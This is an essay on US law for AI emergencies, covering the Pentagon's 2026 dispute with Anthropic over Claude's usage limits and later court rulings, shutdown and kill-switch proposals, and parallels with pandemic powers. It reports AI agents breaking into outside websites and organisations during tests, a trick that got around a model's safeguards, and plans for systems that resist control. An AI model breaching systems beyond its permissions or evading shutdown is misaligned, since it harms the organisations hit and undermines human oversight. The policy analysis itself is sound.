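The government argued that elected officials and commanders, bound by law, should decide how the military fights. It said that if a supplier could veto a lawful mission, soldiers might discover this at the worst moment. The department described this as a practical worry, since an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the government as saying this caused "alarm" at the department and at the contractor that supplied the software.

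Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people without a human decision. It also thought AI could turn scattered, lawfully collected data into mass surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It was willing to lose the contract over these concerns. No one disputed that the department could buy from a more permissive company.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to accept. If he refused, the department would use the Defense Production Act to compel the company, or declare it a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

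### What a priority rating could have compelled

The Pentagon could have used the Act to make three quite different demands, and a priority rating fits them unequally well.

The easiest case is priority service. If a military command's requests to Claude were slow because commercial customers were using the same computers, a rated order could put the military's requests first. Anthropic already sold this service, but the Pentagon had not complained that it was slow.

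A demand for different contract terms is harder to assess. Even a buyer with a rated order has to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment, and Anthropic could say that its two restrictions were regular terms. The government could answer that this phrase refers to matters such as credit and delivery, and that a steel mill filling a rated order cannot choose which tanks the army builds. It could add that Anthropic had already written a special usage policy for government customers, so its terms were evidently negotiable. Both readings are plausible, and no court has ruled on the question.

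The third possible demand is a retrained model, for which a rating looks like a weak basis. Even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, Claude might still have refused some tasks because of how the company had trained it. Anthropic could argue that a Claude without these limits was a new product, which it could refuse to supply even under a rating. The government might call the change a minor adjustment. General Motors had never made ventilators before 2020, but it agreed to build them, whereas the government would be forcing Anthropic's engineers to create something their company opposed. Anthropic would probably also argue that its choices about what a model will say are protected speech.

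Hegseth never invoked the Act, so the dispute produced no ruling on any of these questions.

### What the government did instead

On February 27 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with the company. The ban covered business "unrelated to the military," according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

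Hegseth then made formal designations under two procurement statutes. Both statutes let the department keep a risky supplier out of sensitive systems, but they define the risk differently.

- Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" will do so or will "otherwise manipulate" a product.

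Section 4713 normally requires the government to notify a company and consider its response before excluding it. An official who finds an "urgent national security interest" can act first, much as OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard before taking public comment. On March 3 Hegseth made that finding and also found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

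A company must challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed that challenge there and its other claims in a federal district court in California.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Temporarily blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to stay the section 4713 designation, but speeds up the case |
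| August 27 | District court in California | Rules for Anthropic and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |

The two courts disagreed from the start about who would suffer more from a temporary ruling. Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic in her first ruling, the text of which is in the LessWrong post *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the D.C. Circuit thought the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm." The court weighed this against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology "during an active military conflict."

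In her final ruling in August, Lin called the government's evidence "slim." She held that section 3252 did not cover a company that openly enforced restrictions in its own contract, because such a company is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the administration had appealed her March order.

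### "Otherwise manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the phrase must describe hostile acts because the first items on the list do. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control," whatever the motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks.

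The majority also cited requests from government users that Claude had refused. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

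Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat."

The Supreme Court's narrow reading of "other measures" in the eviction case supports Henderson. Katsas did not limit "otherwise manipulate" in that way. His best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the older one, which suggests it wanted the newer law to reach further. But nearly every software company arranges and controls how its product works, so his definition would let the government treat almost any supplier as a possible risk.

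The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. By Anthropic's account, the majority held that any missing steps before the designation were harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning would excuse an official from hearing a company out whenever he had already made up his mind. In the government's favor, Anthropic knew the objection well after months of negotiation and could contest the decision afterward.

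The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin viewed its actions as punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority viewed them as a customer rejecting a supplier that refused an essential term. Each explanation fits a different part of what the government did. A dispute over how Claude would behave in weapons systems explains why the government kept it out of them, but not why it forbade contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work. Only Lin's case covered that wider ban. Courts made a similar distinction between the vaccine requirement for health workers and the one for contractors.

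According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. The Supreme Court showed less deference to the CDC and OSHA, although both were also dealing with new dangers. Judges generally defer more to the military about its own equipment than to a civilian agency that wants to control the public.

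On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor." The government told the court on November 18 that the case raised no broadly significant question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse wrote.

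### Who had to stop using Claude

The California ruling lifted the section 3252 designation and the wider restrictions, but the section 4713 designation has applied without interruption since March. Some news reports that the ruling had lifted the ban were therefore only partly right. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 designation as an active legal requirement. A company that builds radar for the Pentagon cannot use Claude to write the radar's software, but it can still use Claude in work for a civilian customer.

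The 180 days for removing Claude would have run out around the beginning of September, a few weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. By then the government had probably achieved most of what it wanted from the designation, as it had with its employee vaccine mandate before a judge blocked it. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the department will not have to buy Claude again.

The designation hurt Anthropic but did not make it give in. The company estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business. Yet it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. A contract worth at most $200 million gave the Pentagon little leverage over a company of that size, and losing defense customers evidently did not change its position either.

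Section 4713 would be of limited use against a dangerous model because it does not let the government stop a developer from training the model or selling it to other customers. It does let the government remove a product from its own systems and its contractors' work, which could matter a lot if the product were compromised.

### Contract terms for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies have been writing AI terms into contracts with less conflict. In an April 2025 memorandum on AI purchases, M-25-22, the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission, and to avoid contracts that would make it hard to switch suppliers. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it did not apply to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

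In July 2025, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, only if the models are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay to shut the system down. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must at least ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and limits, and for a way for users to report bad answers.

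The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, went much further in a draft clause in March 2026, about a week after the break with Anthropic. The clause would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and to make sure the systems did not refuse an agency's request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. It would also have required American-made AI and prompt reports of security incidents. These terms would have given civilian agencies roughly what the Pentagon had demanded.

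An OMB memorandum binds federal agencies. Its terms bind a company only once the company signs a contract containing them, so a draft clause is not yet binding. The terms on data and incident reports seem likely to survive a court challenge because they concern the product the government is buying. Even the Eleventh Circuit's ruling against the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors did not rule out such terms.

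Neutrality requirements are a harder case. The government can choose what its own chatbot outputs, but under the Supreme Court's ruling on HIV grants it cannot use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. Although the order covers only models that agencies buy, a developer that trains one model for all its customers might change it for everyone. A court would then have to decide whether the government or the developer had made that choice.

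### The break-ins of summer 2026

Besides the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government portal, and other developers then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). One of those developers, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

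The companies stopped some of their work without a government order. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after another incident, according to AP. These pauses were real sacrifices for companies in a close race. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and officials had no clear power to extend a pause they thought too short.

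Trump responded on September 29 by announcing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing to his administration in the D.C. Circuit. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

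The accord is voluntary, and its deadlines came later. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced the following dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for making sure its models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways.
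- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The government has no penalty for a company that misses these dates. A company that falsely claimed to have met them might face more legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. This gives the accord a little indirect legal force, mainly by discouraging false claims, but it does not make an auditor's standards strict.

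The executive order Trump signed the same day is legally binding, but it mostly governs the words agencies use. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order, Executive Order 14434, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory documents. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The definition may be more important than the change in wording, because a future law or order could use it to decide which companies have duties, as Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

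On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief. Michael had celebrated the ruling against Anthropic by writing that "the hammer of justice has smashed" the company's arguments.

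The Force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it must also review how companies report breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That would limit it to statutes like the ones covered here unless Congress passes a new one. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," so the Force may not be eager to use those laws against American developers.

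The administration does not seem to be preparing an emergency declaration. At the December meeting, officials repeated that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he rejected any international regulation that would "stifle" it.

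Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." A task force cannot punish a company for staying silent unless a statute requires the report. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to require reports on safety tests, might supply that requirement, since a break-in by an AI agent is at least as relevant to national defense as a safety test. Trump could sign an order invoking section 705 in a day, but the section will lapse on December 11 unless Congress renews the Act.

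## How an AI crisis would differ from a pandemic

Congress had diseases, wars or storms in mind when it wrote most of the laws that officials used during the pandemic. Officials who used those laws against a dangerous AI system would face a different kind of threat. Most of the differences would make their job harder, but a few would make it easier.

### The case for the comparison

*Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, recommends pandemic planning as a model for AI, though it concedes that scientists understand viruses much better than AI models and that AI threats are more varied. In both fields, officials have to prepare for a threat that could arrive at any time, in a form they cannot predict. The article draws four lessons from COVID-19: detect the threat early, work out the options in advance, respond quickly, and settle who is in charge. It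 also cites the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19, which has to run drills, clarify which agency does what, and advise the president directly.

Delay is harmful in both a pandemic and an AI crisis because the problem compounds. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. In AI, training becomes more efficient each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years at the slow rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the fast rate, an amount a small company could afford. Rules that now need to cover only a few developers might then have to cover thousands. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting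 frontier development, but the calculation depends only on the estimates.

### Would the law recognize the emergency?

In one scenario, an AI system has broken into utilities' control software and several states have lost power. In another, a developer's tests suggest that a new model could do this, but nothing has happened yet.

| Legal basis | AI-caused blackout | Model that is only feared | What officials could do |
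|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine power (section 361) | No | No | Nothing, since it covers only communicable disease |
| Public health emergency (section 319) | Probably, once patients are in danger | Very unlikely | Relax rules for hospitals |
| Stafford Act emergency | Yes | Arguably | Send federal help and money |
| Stafford Act major disaster | Only if it led to a fire, flood or explosion | No | Send more money |
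| Defense Production Act | Yes | Probably, for protective work | Put government orders first |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only if the threat came largely from abroad | Same | Block foreign transactions |

The Stafford Act's definition of an emergency is broader than its definition of a major disaster. It includes occasions when states need federal help to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe," so a president could arguably declare an emergency before any harm occurs. But nothing in the act lets FEMA order a company to switch off a model.

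The Defense Production Act fits the blackout well because its definition of national defense, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Officials could justify rated orders for transformers and repair crews as restoration. Protection can begin before anything breaks, so officials who feared a model could also give utilities priority for security work. The homeland security part of the definition fits an accident less well, because the act describes homeland security in terms of terrorist attacks.

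A priority rating under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would not stop a dangerous AI model, but the Act's allocation power might, if officials assigned the developer's data center to other work. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) calls the wording of that power "broad, if not breathtaking" and suggests that it might suit an AI emergency. Using the power may require a finding of scarcity, though. That finding was easy to make for masks and might be possible for chips, but it would make little sense for a dangerous model, which is a problem partly because people can copy it so easily.

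The other possible legal bases are weaker. Lawfare argued in May 2026 that courts would probably not let the government use the economic powers act, or a 1934 communications law, to make American developers submit models for review. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* presents a more favorable view of several existing laws, including export controls, but concludes that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

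The federal government has taken frontier models offline once, and it needed no emergency declaration. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The order is unpublished, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably rested on export control rules, which let the department impose a license requirement by letter, without public comment.

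Rozenshtein finds that basis plausible but uncertain. A foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server may not be receiving an export, and the House had passed a bill in January to close that gap. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the main statute people use to sue agencies, so they are hard to challenge. The order also reached American users only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign ones. A company with better records could have obeyed it and kept the model running for Americans.

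State law might be easier to trigger. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many state statutes define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let the governor suspend regulations and commandeer property. Courts might not let a governor use such a law against a model that has harmed nobody. California's government evidently thinks its existing powers are not enough, since it proposed a new one to halt models in November 2026.

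Not every country has chosen to leave the gap that exists in federal law. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### Making more of something, or stopping it

The pandemic powers that worked best increased the supply of ventilators, vaccines and people to give the shots. Some AI emergencies would call for the same approach. After the blackout, for example, the government would want to buy patches, spare equipment and engineers' time, and the Warp Speed contracts would be a good model.

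An AI model feared to be dangerous would need to be halted, and American law says little about how to order that. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system or be able to stop it, and none fully explained how to coordinate a shutdown, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could restart.

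Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal or institutional authority in cases of economic, informational or societal harm, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents that act on their own. The classification is rough, but it suggests a new legal power would not be enough in the cases officials fear most.

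Stopping a useful product also hurts the people who rely on it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the June shutdown harmed cyber defenders, the people it was supposed to help. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no proportionate remedies between those extremes. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply some. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could first order a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and companies might have to move customers to an earlier version.

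### A few companies with good lawyers

An AI developer under a halt order would have much more reason to sue the government than vaccine makers did during the pandemic. Vaccine makers wanted government contracts, while the developer would lose revenue every day the order lasted. It might, however, welcome a rule that also stopped its competitors.

Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to pause a risky project, with invented payoffs. If both pause, each gains 5. If both continue, each gains only 3, because an accident becomes more likely. If just one continues, it gains 7 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue. A rule binding both would raise each rival's gain from 3 to 5, but an order binding only one would leave that one with nothing while the other gained 7.

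Anthropic's behavior in 2026 roughly fits this. It disputed the June order, which applied to it alone, but according to Perez it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and clear statutory process. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Anthropic's call to pace development. But endorsing an essay commits a company to little, and large developers may also like rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

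Officials would therefore face a trade-off between an order to one company and a rule for the whole industry. The order is narrower and less likely to raise a major question, but the company will probably resist it. The company might support an industry-wide rule, but that rule would look more like the eviction ban, and a single unhappy developer could still challenge it in court.

Enforcement would be much easier than it was in the pandemic. The OSHA rule covered 84 million workers, while the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only the few companies with a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year.

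But a company that the government singles out has stronger constitutional arguments than someone subject to a general rule. Due process normally requires notice and a hearing before officials take a particular person's property, but there is an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterward. An AI stop order with a fast hearing would probably pass the same test. A claim for compensation like the landlords' would be weaker, since courts have often let the government stop a dangerous use of property without paying.

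Vaccine makers had no close equivalent to AI companies' free-speech claims. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's weights. It also treats limits on release as a possible prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. A company's claim is stronger if officials seem to be punishing its opinions or its refusal to cooperate. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael of the Super Intelligence Force said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate," a remark that a company challenging such an order would quote.

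### Who holds the evidence

By 2021 anyone could look up the number of new infections, and judges who disagreed about the eviction ban did not seriously disagree about how many people were sick. Signs that an AI model is dangerous, by contrast, are mostly in the developer's own test results.

In June, the two sides disagreed about basic facts. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI czar David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

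An AI crisis would differ less from the pandemic's first weeks, when a faulty test hid most of the cases. AI incidents can be just as unclear, even to the developer. Hugging Face stopped the July break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez.

Reporting laws should help a little, though a developer still has to recognize an incident before reporting it. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires large developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, while New York's law will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Europe's voluntary code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

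Secrecy could help the government early in a court case, because judges tend to defer to it on national security. That advantage may shrink as the case continues. Landlords challenging eviction bans during the pandemic could not tell a judge much about the virus, but an AI developer knows its own model better than the government does and can produce its own experts and tests.

### Overnight damage and easy copying

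COVID-19 took weeks to fill hospitals, but an AI system that had already broken into many computers might do most of its damage overnight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some incidents could move faster than people can decide what to do.

For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts used in a stock market crash. For a system that actively resists control, he wants officials to plan a series of increasingly drastic steps, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and, in the worst case, electricity. An automatic breaker would trip before a secretary could sign a finding, so the authority for it has to exist beforehand.

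Speed gives the government one legal advantage. The Supreme Court's fastest ruling on a federal pandemic measure took six days, so a halt that needs to last only a weekend might be over before the Court could hear a challenge. A trial judge, however, can act within hours.

The ease of copying AI models makes early action even more important. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which someone could copy in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Once a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy has been deleted.

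Before the weights get out, however, a model is much easier to contain than a virus, because it runs in data centers with known addresses and power supplies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutting down a system there relatively straightforward, but expects serious difficulty once it has spread to personal computers. Protecting the weights may therefore do more good than a legal power to shut systems down. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger security for weights. The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on systems that companies run for customers, so it would not help much once a model's weights were public.

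### Rivals abroad and no obvious end

Countries competed for vaccines, but each also gained when others controlled the virus, because infected travelers and new variants crossed borders. A country that halts its own AI development, by contrast, may simply fall behind. CEPA says Chinese competitors gained ground from the 18-day shutdown in June. That is too short to show much about a longer halt, but officials would worry about losing ground.

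Barnett thinks sustained restraint needs an international agreement, under which states would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and verify each other's compliance. The pandemic statutes do not authorize anything like that. It would need a treaty or new legislation, and foreign governments would have to agree.

The pandemic also had a plausible end. Vaccines arrived, deaths fell, and the government let the emergency expire. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous model does not fade in the same way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a global halt until researchers can justify confidence that continuing is safe, and estimates that this could take decades.

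An emergency order is poorly suited to a halt of that length. Courts and voters became less tolerant of emergency powers within a year or two of COVID-19's arrival. According to the Cato Institute, Michigan's highest court struck down a law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them.

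An order about a specific flaw is easier to end. In June the government restored access in stages after Anthropic trained a filter against the trick that had caused the alarm. If an order states what repair is required, the developer knows what to work on and a judge can tell whether the emergency is over.

### Plans for an AI emergency

Most recent proposals ask governments to prepare before they need to act. They differ mainly in what they would prepare.

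*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) starts with basic information, such as where the major data centers are and how officials could quickly shut one down. Perez would legally require a working means of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would also give officials emergency authority over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and independent evaluators access to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues would have developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model shows particular dangerous abilities. They compare these commitments to building codes that require fire resistance, rather than to fire escapes.

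A California proposal would let officials order an immediate halt to an AI model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, lift it when the danger passes, and investigate afterward. The legislature has not yet acted on the proposal.

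Gruetzemacher comes closest to proposing a stockpile. He would strengthen food, medicine and power supplies so that the country could tolerate a major shutdown. This would save lives and make officials more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. A tested backup for a hospital's AI software is useful in the same way as a warehouse of masks. The backup would also help in an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted if no AI emergency came.

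Some experts doubt that any of this would work well. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American specialists and found limited optimism about legal and policy measures, though the survey took place in early 2025, before the recent break-ins. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason, for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately in a cyber emergency. He also expects companies to meet the law's requirements and then stop competing on safety. Drills could cheaply test Thierer's first objection. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of an AI crisis exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers.

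Plans and drills can also go to waste. *Disease Outbreak and National Security* describes how outgoing Obama officials ran a pandemic exercise for Trump's incoming team and left it a written playbook. The Trump White House later merged the office responsible for pandemics into a larger one, and the playbook did not prevent the slow start on testing. Biden restored the office, but by executive action, so a later president could abolish it again. The same is true of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up without legislation.

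## What the surviving and failed measures had in common

Even with a good plan and a trained team, an official needs legal power to act. The pandemic measures used the law in various ways, and their outcomes differed greatly.

| Measure | Form of action | Wording of the statute | Past use | Who had to obey, and had they agreed? | In court | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings | Paid order | Names the power | Decades | Suppliers, no | Almost no challenges | Put vaccine makers first in line, added little capacity |
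| Warp Speed agreements | Purchase | Names the type of agreement | Decades, rarely this large | Companies that signed, yes | Only suits over disclosure | Vaccines within a year |
| PREP Act immunity | Liability shield | Very detailed | Smaller emergencies | Injured people, no | Usually held for vaccines and tests | Companies took part, few injured people got paid |
| CARES Act aid | Spending under a new law | Very detailed | None needed | Recipients, yes | Little dispute over authority | Fast but badly targeted |
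| Student debt cancellation | Benefit | "Waive or modify" | Much smaller changes | Nobody, though a loan servicer would have lost fees | Struck down 6–3 | No debt canceled |
| CDC eviction bans | Command | "Necessary" regulations, "other measures" | Quarantine, bans on animal sales | Landlords, no | Ended 6–3 | Fewer eviction filings, unclear effect on the virus |
| Title 42 expulsions | Command | Names the power to keep people out | Almost none | Migrants, no | Lasted until the emergency ended | About 2.8 million expulsions, doubtful health benefit |
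| OSHA rule | Command | Names emergency standards for "grave danger" | Ten standards, none requiring vaccination or testing | Large employers, no | Blocked 6–3 | Never fully enforced |
| Health-worker rule | Funding condition | "Health and safety" of patients | Many conditions, none on vaccination | Health facilities, formally yes | Allowed 5–4 | More vaccination, some loss of staff |
| Contractor mandate | Contract term | "Economical and efficient" purchasing | Decades of orders on other subjects | Contractors, formally yes | Lost in three of four appeals courts | Some early vaccinations |
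| Federal employee mandate | Employer's order | Employees' "conduct" | Ordinary workplace rules | Civilian employees, partly | Blocked nationwide | 92.5 percent had a dose before the ruling |

### Precise words

Congress had explicitly granted the powers to prioritize government purchase orders, grant immunity and bar people from entering the country, and the measures that used these powers survived. The eviction ban, debt cancellation and the contractor mandate failed because they relied on vaguer statutory language.

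Two rulings from the same day do not fit the pattern. OSHA's statute described emergency standards in some detail, and the agency lost. The health secretary relied on a general clause about what was "necessary" for patients' health and safety and won, although the CDC had lost under a statute that uses the same word.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, objects to how courts read the CDC's statute. She told Stanford Health Policy that judges dismissed "other measures" as meaningless, although legislators write such phrases because they cannot predict what an emergency will require. The health-worker ruling suggests that general words can still authorize a measure close to what the agency normally does.

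### Past practice and payment

Past practice explains fairly well why the eviction ban failed, since nobody had used the quarantine law on landlords before. It also explains why priority ratings caused so little trouble. But the health-worker case showed that whether past practice supports a measure depends on how closely a judge wants the old measures to match the new one.

Payment doesn't seem to explain which measures survived either, even though people who take the government's money have in some sense agreed to its terms. Debt cancellation lost in court despite requiring nothing of anyone, while the PREP Act, which takes away people's right to sue without their consent, has mostly survived legal challenges.

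Title 42 and the contractor mandate are the hardest cases for both explanations. Title 42 was a pure command with almost no precedent, and it lasted more than three years. The contractor mandate came with payment, formal consent and decades of presidential orders about contractors, yet most of the appeals courts that considered it ruled against it. Someone who knew only those facts about the two measures would probably have predicted the opposite results.

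The wording of the statutes helps explain both outcomes, since the Title 42 law is about keeping people out of the country and the Procurement Act does not mention health. Access to the courts also helps explain them, since contractors had it and expelled migrants mostly did not.

### Plaintiffs, timing and politics

Courts never ruled on some measures, such as the Warp Speed agreements, because no one was willing to sue. Having willing plaintiffs did not determine how courts ruled on the others, since about half the states challenged the health-worker rule in court and lost. In the Title 42 case, the plaintiffs who mattered most at the end were states suing to keep the policy in place.

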